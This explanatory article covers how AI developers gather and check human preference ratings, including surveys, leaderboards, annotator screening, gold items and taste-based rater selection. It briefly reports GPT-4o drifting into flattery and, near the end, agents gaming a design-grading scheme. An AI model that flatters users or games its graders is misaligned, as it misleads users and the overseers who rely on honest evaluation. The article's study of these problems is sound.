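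The survey had 22 demographic groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three American political affiliations and five British ones. Most participants belonged to several groups. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at the same time. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. Sending the same messages to both models made the comparison fair, but any follow-up question had to make sense as a response to both. Participants could also see which model replied faster, even though the names were hidden. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and removed them after three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

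Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales. Participants hardly distinguished many of these qualities, so a developer who asks the public for 30 scores may get only four distinct measures. For example, participants' ratings of how effective a model was and how well it reasoned were so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate the two statistically.

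The 28 models make 378 possible pairs, and each demographic group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about five to seven per pair. The researchers therefore analysed all the data together, with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. A's advantage, η, is the general gap between the models plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. ν measures how readily people call a tie on that dimension. For two evenly matched models η is zero, so the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), which is 10% if ν is 0.22 and 65% if it is 3.7. The method keeps a group's adjustments close to zero when there is little evidence from that group, so a few unusual votes cannot produce a dramatic result. The final ranking weights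 the adjustments by population shares. Petrova and colleagues describe these shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from elsewhere.

Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, but most participants probably saw nothing that would test a model's ethics, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and sport and cooking were among the most common subjects. Petrova and colleagues recommend special scenarios for such questions. Without the tie button, many people would have had to pick a winner at random, and the developer would have recorded these guesses as opinions about safety.

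People's preferences among models differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older people. The ranking covers 2025 models and is out of date. Some of the differences in rank are noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise would have affected the ethnic and political rankings too, so it is unlikely to explain the larger effect of age.

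Older participants were also less decisive. They called the overall contest a tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group, and the figures for task performance were 39% and 32%.

The evidence on combinations of characteristics is weaker. In Britain, ethnicity and politics together shifted tie rates by up to 8.5 percentage points beyond what either predicted alone. But there were only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK, and with a tie rate near 10%, the margin of error for a group that small is about 12 points.

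### Volunteers and product users

HUMAINE paid its participants £9 an hour for about 15 minutes each, which comes to a little over £50,000 before any fees. Developers can also get the public's judgement free, from volunteers or from people already using a product.

| Source | Who answers | What they judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited sample, such as HUMAINE | People selected to match a population | Set questions or topics of their own | Panel members may differ from people who never join panels |
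| Volunteers, as on Arena | Anyone who visits the site | Their own prompts | Nobody knows which population they represent |
| Product users, as in ChatGPT | Customers who are shown two replies | Their own tasks | Non-users are missing, and clicks may be careless |

The best-known volunteer site is Arena, which was called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Volunteers bring a constant supply of new prompts, which developers cannot memorise, but even millions of votes do not make the volunteers representative of the public. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but performed markedly worse in some languages.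 To do as well as possible for the worst-served language group, they had to split the prompts among four models.

A developer can also tune a model to please the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing, though the site listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

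Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. If a company submits 27 identical models and each score has a margin of 27 points either way, as one score in the dispute did, the highest score will be about 27 points above the model's true value on average. In its reply, Arena estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, so if this estimate is right, luck is a minor problem for any model that stays on the site. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

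The two sides are closer on some figures than their language suggests. Arena objected that open models receive 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding Singh and colleagues' estimate for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

But Arena's estimate of the luck involved does not answer the objection to selective publication. The software developer Willison complained that Arena's early responses skipped this objection, even though being able to quietly withdraw weaker versions gives a company a reason to game the ranking. Some of the selected model's advantage will also be real, because it is the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether a particular developer benefits depends on how closely its customers resemble Arena's voters.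 Arena also has a commercial interest, as its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Product users at least belong to a population that the developer cares about. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two replies and asks which is better. The user knows what they wanted, and may know the subject better than any hired rater. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and the company can't include gold items or ask them to judge the same pair twice. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o also showed how easily rewarding immediate approval can encourage flattery.

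Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful users. The company takes the two replies from models of different strength and records how often each user picks the stronger one:

P(picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who is fully attentive. If μ is 70%, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The company then trains only on the choices of attentive users. It needs a long record for each person, because someone who clicks at random will pick the stronger model at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

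A more serious problem is that the method can mistake an unusual preference for carelessness. In its simplest form it assumes that μ is the same for everybody, but HUMAINE's age groups disagreed about which models were better. If the standard were based on younger users' choices, an older user who carefully and consistently preferred a different model would look inattentive, and the company would discard their votes. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails. A company that does neither may make its data more consistent by removing a minority's votes.

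### Differences between countries

HUMAINE covers only two countries, both rich and mostly English-speaking. PRISM, an earlier dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, collected ratings from people in many countries. However, *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of the same kind, describes PRISM as heavily weighted towards Western countries. The models PRISM's participants rated are now obsolete, but researchers still use the dataset, mainly to study how people rate models.

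*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 66% of the comparisons in Meta's Community Alignment dataset are in languages other than English (Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi). The dataset is large enough to study single countries. *PLURAL* kept only the prompts that participants had written themselves, which still left 53,988 rows of data from India and 32,648 from Brazil.

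Meta's researchers found that translating a survey is not enough if the replies participants compare are all alike. A model tends to give much the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. If a user asks whether to move away from ageing parents for a job, and both replies recommend following one's ambitions, an Indian and an Italian participant can disagree only about the phrasing. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately varied replies, which made it easier for a model to learn what different people want. Participants also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, so a developer can check whether people in two countries disagree about values or only about the length of the replies.

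The dataset cannot show how often national differences matter in ordinary use, because participants were told to talk about something important to them or representative of their values, such as religion, family or politics. This is a sensible way to avoid HUMAINE's problem with ties, but it produces more disagreement than topics such as recipes and football scores would. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to show that people are divided over a reply. With ten people, however, the margin of error is 31 points, so a single prompt gives little information about how a whole country is divided.

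### Do annotators have preferences at all?

All of these methods assume that people already have opinions on what a survey asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people also make up preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. People may also understand a word like "helpful" differently, and so disagree about a reply even though they want the same thing from it.

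Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. One PRISM participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that the researchers considered equivalent. When the researchers removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, developers are training models partly on noise, and better ways of combining votes will not fix that.

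The examples are striking, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In PRISM, the researchers counted 136 pairs of ratings as inconsistent because the same person had given similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have thought one reply better than the other. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same, and classed 25 as showing no real preference. All 25 concerned greetings, similar pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those four was among the 25. These results are therefore poor support for the claim that people lack opinions about the subjects that matter most for alignment.

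The 18.6% figure has a different problem, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They compared how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. Nobody was asked to rate the same prompt twice. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for a named child's records has good reason to rate them differently, but under this measure the difference would count towards their inconsistency.

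The people who counted as consistent on this measure were also stricter, rating prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the others therefore makes the panel stricter and pushes borderline prompts above 50, the threshold between harmless and harmful. There are no correct labels to check whether the new classifications are better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

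The 18.6% figure may be too high. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. If so, dropping the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when half the annotators are dropped at random.

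The best reply to the argument is that a survey can be accurate even when individual answers are unstable, because people's inconsistencies may cancel out in the average, as independent errors do in a majority vote. In PluriHarms, they cancelled out for one pair of prompts but not for another. When ninety people rated two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, about 22% of them changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor requests, about 24% changed their rating by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7.

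About the same share of people wavered in both cases, but in the reactor case more of them wavered in the same direction, so a larger sample would not have closed the gap. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor request with the higher average mentions ignoring alarms, which some people may reasonably have found more reckless. Even so, a developer who had used only one wording could not have known that the result depended on it.

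Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, to find unreliable annotators. They estimate that this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But judging one person's reliability takes 15 to 20 repeated items, which is practical for paid raters who label hundreds of items but not for members of the public who answer ten questions. For a public survey, it is more practical to offer a "no preference" option and to word the question in two ways, showing each version to a random half of the sample. With 1,067 people, chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of about 6 points between the halves. If the preferred chatbot changes with the wording, the developer should not report that the public prefers either one.

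## Selecting, training and checking skilled raters

A skilled rater can do the job badly in a way that a member of the public giving an opinion can't, because the developer has a written standard to compare the rater's labels with. The developer can therefore test applicants before hiring them, teach them the standard and keep checking their work. These checks measure how closely a rater follows the standard, but not whether the standard is good.

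### Screening applicants

A good screening test asks applicants to do a small piece of the job. Prolific uses three such tests for its AI taskers. In the fact-checking test, applicants find factual errors in a text, highlight them and cite references that disprove them. In the comparative reasoning test, they choose the best of several AI responses using set criteria and justify the choice. In the structured writing test, they write step-by-step instructions for an everyday task, such as preparing a drink, and Prolific scores the instructions for clarity, order, completeness and accessibility.

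One of Prolific's tests requires applicants to highlight a false passage and prove it false, so they can't pass by calling every text suspicious. The writing test asks them to explain how to make a drink. Most people already know how to do this, so the test measures how well they explain things rather than what they know. Prolific's description of the tests includes no pass rates or evidence that people who pass produce better data than people who fail. A customer could check this by giving both groups the same tasks with known answers.

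OpenAI explained its screening for InstructGPT in more detail. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to do four things:

- mark which prompts and outputs were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
- rank several model answers to the same prompt
- write answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech

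The researchers did the marking and ranking themselves and looked for applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time and had an average writing score of 6. Both cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. They included the last question because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

The cutoff for rankings was demanding, since the researchers in OpenAI's earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another only about that often. Passing the test must have depended partly on having similar opinions. The resulting team was young and geographically concentrated. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

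Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned these people's quirks. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose choices were used in training. The unscreened contractors had similar preferences to the labellers, but they came from the same vendors, so this similarity is only weak evidence about people in general.

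The example is old because OpenAI stopped publishing such details. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and prepare annotators, found no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

A paid trial tests whether applicants can keep up the work, not only whether they can do it once. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, applicants worked for a few hours and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller, which was roughly two days' work at about ten minutes each. The researchers agreed with the labellers 74% of the time, and the labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Careful hiring was worthwhile because five contractors produced about half of the data.

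### How long a screening test should be

Suppose an applicant answers 20 gold items and needs 16 correct answers to pass. If they are right with probability p on each item, independently, the probability that they pass is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 16 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are correct. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 96% chance.

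How well this test works depends on who applies. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are weak raters who are right 70% of the time, and the other 200 are strong raters who are right 90% of the time, about 190 weak raters and 191 strong ones will pass, so about half of the people hired will be weak.

| Test | Weak applicants who pass | Strong applicants who pass | Weak people among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
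| 20 items, pass mark 16 | 24% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 items, pass mark 18 | 4% | 68% | 17% |
| 40 items, pass mark 32 | 11% | 98% | 31% |
| Two tests of 20 items, pass mark 16 in each | 6% | 92% | 20% |
| 100 items, pass mark 80 | 2% | Over 99% | 6% |

A higher pass mark keeps out weak applicants but also rejects a third of the strong ones. A longer test makes fewer of both errors, but it needs more gold items and takes more of the applicants' time. Two short tests are a reasonable compromise, because only the 381 people who pass the first need to take the second. A developer can use a 20-item test to decide who gets a paid trial, but shouldn't hire on that basis alone.

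Retakes make it much easier for weak applicants to pass a screening test. A weak applicant who can take the 20-item test three times has a 56% chance of passing at least once. The developer should limit the number of attempts and use new items for each.

### Guidelines, practice and calibration

Few applicants will interpret a word like "helpful" as the developer intends, so good guidelines explain each rule with examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers that an answer should not invent context. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't add that the writer is free next weekend. But if the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model may make up the contents. The two examples show where the rule stops applying, which would be hard to convey in a definition.

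The instructions also covered conflicts between the criteria. Labellers were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could prefer a much more helpful one if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. If two answers were harmful in different ways and labellers could not tell which was worse, they were to mark a tie.

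These priorities applied only to the final evaluation. When the same labellers were producing training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. A labeller could therefore correctly rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages. A developer who doesn't record which version of the guidelines applied to each label may later mistake the reversal for carelessness.

Annotation managers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) had to choose between guidelines that were complete and guidelines that people would read. A pilot helps show which rules are worth adding. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used a pilot of about 50 items to find missing rules, answer annotators' questions and revise the guidelines before the real work began. Five people then labelled each item, and all five gave different labels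 only about 1% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements, but the evidence is weak because an unclear rule usually divides people between two interpretations, not five.

A pilot can also show that the categories are badly defined. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two native Arabic speakers sorted 1,000 posts about anxiety into categories and agreed on 51.1% of them (kappa 0.378). The three most common kinds of disagreement all involved the residual category, for posts that fitted nowhere else. On the 513 posts that both people had placed in other categories, kappa was 0.514. That figure overstates agreement because it leaves out many of the hardest posts, but it shows the developer that the boundary of the residual category is the first to rewrite.

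New raters then practise on items for which the developer can explain the right answer. Once they have learned the rules, they join calibration meetings, where raters compare their answers on the same items. They should label the items alone beforehand, because otherwise their agreement may only show who argued most persuasively. They can then spend the meeting on their disagreements, and somebody should add each decision to the guidelines as a new case.

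*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) shows why checking new annotators' work is necessary. A newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while two experienced annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. After correction for chance, the newcomer's agreement with them was close to zero (0.08 and 0.11). An annotator who marks more than twice as many items as their colleagues is probably applying a different threshold, which discussing borderline cases can correct. The newcomer wasn't necessarily wrong, though, and after several rounds of discussion the researchers also revised the guidelines.

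### What disagreement can mean

When two raters disagree, one of them may have been careless, the guidelines may be unclear, the item may be ambiguous, or the raters may hold different views. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychology and survey research to separate such causes. They treat each label as an imperfect measurement:

label = true answer + item difficulty + rater's tendency + momentary lapse

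Item difficulty affects everybody who sees the item. A rater's tendency, such as strictness, affects everything that the rater does. A momentary lapse affects one person on one occasion, perhaps because they were tired. The sum stands for a rater's inclination towards a label, which a further formula converts into a probability. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the single true answer with one for each rater:

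rater's own answer = shared answer + rater's interpretation of this item

A developer can estimate these quantities only if several people label the same items and some of them do so more than once. Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Everyone explained their labels. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

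A typical judgement had about a 90% chance of being favourable, but some judges were much stricter than others. On the same item, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept 76% of labels, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept 97%. Some pairs also accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict, which suggests that they interpreted the task similarly.

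The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. People were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones, which is more informative. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, they should have been more likely to reject their labels on the ambiguous items.

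Four people are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, rather than because they share a considered view. The method is still useful because each cause leaves a different pattern in the records and calls for a different response. The remedies in the table largely follow Harvey and colleagues' recommendations.

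| Cause | What the developer is likely to see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary carelessness | A rater gives different answers to the same item | Give feedback, shorten sessions |
| A rater's general strictness or leniency | One rater's labels lean the same way on most items | Calibrate or retrain that rater |
| Unclear guidelines | Raters divide over one type of item and cite different rules | Rewrite the rule and relabel those items |
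| Too little information in the item | Raters explain that they had to guess | Add context or remove the item |
| Different views | Each rater repeats their answer and gives a good reason for it | Keep both answers, or have the developer decide the policy |

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They confused negative and neutral statements throughout the project, because Setswana speakers often criticise indirectly. In later batches, they began to confuse all the categories with one another. The researchers attributed this change to problems with the annotation work, including annotators labelling without much thought, because the language itself had not become more ambiguous partway through.

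Some disagreements disappear when raters review them. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators examined their own disagreements over toxic comments. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different answers that could both be true as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted the other person's interpretation as reasonable.

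A manager who treats every disagreement as an error will penalize annotators who made no mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay for it. This was unfair to the annotators, and it couldn't have helped if the instructions caused the disagreement, because any replacements would have had to follow the same instructions.

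### High agreement from a shared bias

Raters who share a shortcut can agree with each other more often than raters who read carefully. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 60% of comparisons. Careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, whichever is longer. Hasty raters choose the longer answer without reading in 70% of comparisons and are as accurate as careful raters in the rest.

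| | Careful raters | Hasty raters |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 80% | 66% |
| Agree with each other | 68% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Choose the better answer when it is longer | 80% | 94% |
| Choose the better answer when it is shorter | 80% | 24% |

The hasty raters are worse at the job but look more reliable. Kappa doesn't reveal the problem, because it corrects only for chance agreement, and the hasty raters don't agree by chance. A manager who dismissed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would lose the careful ones.

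Gold items can make this worse. If the longer answer is correct in every gold item, hasty raters will score 94% and careful raters 80%. The developer should therefore include plenty of gold items in which the shorter answer is better, because hasty raters would do worse than chance on those.

A confident tone can have the same effect as length. Raters who can't easily check a claim may take a firm tone as a sign of knowledge, and if they all do, they will agree on the same mistake. A developer can test for this with gold items in which the wrong answer sounds more confident, or with pairs of answers that state the same facts and differ only in how confidently they state them. These biases matter a great deal in preference comparisons because the training that uses those comparisons is, as Lambert describes it, largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

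Two groups of raters can also each be consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an AI judge with two panels of people who had rated the same summaries. Both panels' average ratings were reliable (0.79 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect), but the AI judge's scores agreed strongly with one panel's and were uncorrelated with the other's. A developer who had hired only one panel could not have told from its reliability which result to expect. The researchers could not identify what caused the difference or show that either panel was right, and they tested only one dataset, because few datasets include two separate panels. The AI judge's scores also tended to follow the length of the summaries, so this habit may not be limited to people.

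### Gold items, repeated items and dismissal

Raters who pass a test may later become tired or bored, so developers hide gold items, which have known answers, in the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items need nearly certain answers and should look like the rest. A wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness if people could reasonably disagree about the question, and careless raters can concentrate only on the gold items if they stand out.

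They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, who judged which of two AI answers was safer. Each person completed nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer. The other half saw the same comparisons with an added sentence telling them which answer to select.

| Type of check | Accuracy on other items: passed both checks | Failed at least one |
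|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The two groups differed by 11 points with the ordinary-looking items and by 7 with the explicit instructions. The result is plausible, but with 45 people in each half and seven other items per person, the 4-point difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. Two checks are also very few, since someone clicking at random will pass both a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

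To find enough gold items, they suggest choosing the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain, then having experts check the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain. This saves work, but a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will be most certain about pairs in which the preferred answer is long. Without a careful expert check, the gold items could then reward raters for the same bias the items should detect. Easy items also can't show how well a rater handles hard ones. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had found that gold items systematically miss problems when they don't represent the rest of the work.

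When there are no correct answers, a company can check a rater by having a senior rater or expert label some of the same items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many items this would take. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal reviewer would need to inspect between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels to distinguish a committed rater from a less careful one reasonably well. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that could afford that many expert reviews might as well have the experts do the labelling, though it would then need a way to assess the experts.

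Their alternative is to give the rater some items twice. If a rater is attentive on a share a of items and guesses on the rest, the probability of giving the same answer both times is

P(same answer) = 1/2 + a × (1 − d) / 2

Here d accounts for attentive people who change their minds. If d is 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats their answer 95% of the time and a rater who is attentive on 80% of items repeats it 86% of the time, a gap of 9 points. The gap is much smaller when the raters are compared with an expert on items that are close calls. If three-quarters of careful people prefer the same answer to each item, and the expert has the same 75% chance of preferring it, the fully attentive rater would agree with the expert 62.5% of the time and the less attentive rater 60% of the time.

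Repeating about eight items exposes most people who click at random, but distinguishing the two raters in the example with 95% confidence takes roughly 100. Repetition also can't detect a shared bias, since a rater who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Although this check is useful, researchers rarely report it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported whether annotators agreed with themselves.

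These scores are all a poor basis for automatic dismissal. Suppose a developer hides 20 gold items in each week's work and dismisses any rater who gets fewer than 16 right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of failing each week, but a 68% chance of failing at least once in six months. If the developer instead adds up the scores over four weeks and requires 64 correct answers out of 80, the chance of wrongly dismissing this rater falls to about 1% over the six months. A rater who is right 70% of the time would still have only a 3% chance of passing the first four-week check.

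A low score should lead to a review, in which a senior rater labels some of the person's recent items without seeing the original labels and compares the two sets. If the reviewer finds the same mistake in several people's work, the guidelines probably need revising. Dismissal makes sense when only one person makes the errors and keeps making them after feedback. If a developer promotes the raters who agree most with the current reviewers, each generation of reviewers will resemble the last, including in its mistakes. It is safer to promote people for their scores on independently checked items and the quality of their explanations.

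### Bonuses for careful work

A fixed payment gives raters little financial reason to take more care than the checks require, so some developers pay bonuses. In the experiment with 90 participants, people who passed both checks received a bonus worth half their base pay. Every participant could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made anyone more careful.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of bonus mathematically. One is a single payment for passing a threshold, such as giving consistent answers to 85 of 100 repeated items. The other adds a fixed amount for every consistent answer. A threshold bonus is easy to explain, but a rater who is confident of passing gains nothing from extra care and may do only enough to pass.

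They measured how far each scheme falls short of an ideal one, in which the company can see exactly how much care a rater takes. For n checked items, the shortfall is roughly proportional to

- 1 / √(n × log n) for the threshold bonus
- 1 / n for the rising bonus

If the company checks 400 items instead of 100, the shortfall falls to about 44% of its original size with the threshold bonus and 25% with the rising bonus. No other form of scheme can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the rising bonus.

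These results come from a model in which raters understand the scheme and weigh their pay against their effort. The researchers used real preference data to study the checks but did not try the bonuses on working raters. Real people may be anxious about variable pay, or may find an easier way to be consistent, such as following a fixed rule. A developer should therefore base bonuses on both repeated items and gold items, so that a consistent shortcut doesn't earn a bonus. Hourly pay, which OpenAI used for WebGPT, at least removes the incentive to rush through items.

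### Selecting people for taste

Developers can write a rule about unnecessary warnings, but not one that separates a beautiful web page from a merely tidy one. That judgment requires raters with taste, and developers can't use gold items to identify them. Developers commonly look for these raters in three ways, each with a different weakness.

- **Portfolio:** The developer examines work that the applicant has made. This is evidence of skill, but a good designer may be a poor judge of styles unlike their own, or unable to explain a judgement.
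- **Nomination:** People with a good reputation recommend others. They may recognise talent that a test would miss, but they are likely to nominate people with similar training and opinions.
- **Agreement with recognised judges:** The applicant ranks works that respected judges have already ranked. This gives the developer a score, but one that measures resemblance to those judges.

Skilled raters can share a real standard of quality, since the trained readers in the study of literary passages agreed with each other far more than the general readers did.

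Taste Labs, which launched in June 2026 with $18.5 million in funding, finds raters through nomination. According to AI Engineer's *Taste Labs*, people the company has vetted for aesthetic judgement nominate others, and software helps them assess work more consistently. This Week in Startups' *Why AI has no taste and how to fix it* (2026) reports that the company calls its paid evaluators "TasteMakers". Taste Labs sells their preferences, reasoning and rubrics to AI developers.

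The company's founder, Thais Castello Branco (2026), explained its method in a conference talk, *Ending AI Slop*. Castello Branco argued that "great design" is too vague to judge, but that a company's brand is a set of choices about colours, typography, spacing, texture and motion. When an AI agent designs a new page for the brand, graders can check each choice separately. They shouldn't simply compare the page with existing ones, because the agent may have found a new and valid way to use the same elements.

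Some qualities are easier to check than others, so Taste Labs tries to match each quality with a suitable method. The table shows this for an invented example, a page for a finance firm.

| Quality | A possible question | Who or what could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Does the page use only the brand's colours? | A program |
| Alignment | Do the columns and headings line up? | A program or a skilled rater |
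| Style | Does the page suit a cautious finance firm? | Designers who know such firms |
| Creativity | Does it use the brand in a fresh way? | Several designers, whose disagreements the developer keeps |

This also helps to interpret disagreement. If two designers disagree about whether the columns line up, Castello Branco would suspect an error, but if they disagree about style, she would treat the difference as useful information. She also looks for specific comments, and prefers to link each one to the code that produces the feature it describes. A model can learn more from "this heading is too close to the image", linked to the relevant line, than from a paragraph of general praise.

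Separate scores can miss the quality of the whole. A page may use the right colours and typefaces and line up perfectly but still be dull. Developers should therefore also ask for an overall judgement, and look closely at pages where it differs from the separate scores. Models can also exploit the scores. AI Engineer reports that in Taste Labs' own exploratory research, agents that had to rebuild web pages to match a brand found ways to game the grading.

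Castello Branco said that a small amount of data from people with excellent taste gives "far better results" than a large amount of noisy data. She gave no measurements, and she acknowledged that Taste Labs often doesn't learn from its customers which data caused which improvement. The claim may be right, but so far it is a vendor's opinion about the data it sells. A developer could test it by spending the same budget on data from vetted designers and on data from ordinary skilled raters, training a model on each, and having new judges compare the outputs without knowing which model produced them. The judges should include designers the vendor did not select and people from the product's intended audience.

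The most serious objection to selecting people for taste is that it makes one group's preferences everybody's default. Prolific's Enzo Blindow told The AI Report that if AI-made work becomes dominant and the same couple of thousand people decide what is better, nuance will fade and marginalised communities will slowly disappear from the conversation. Prolific has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to a much larger and more varied population, but the danger is real. Recruiting by nomination makes it worse, because people are likely to nominate others like themselves.

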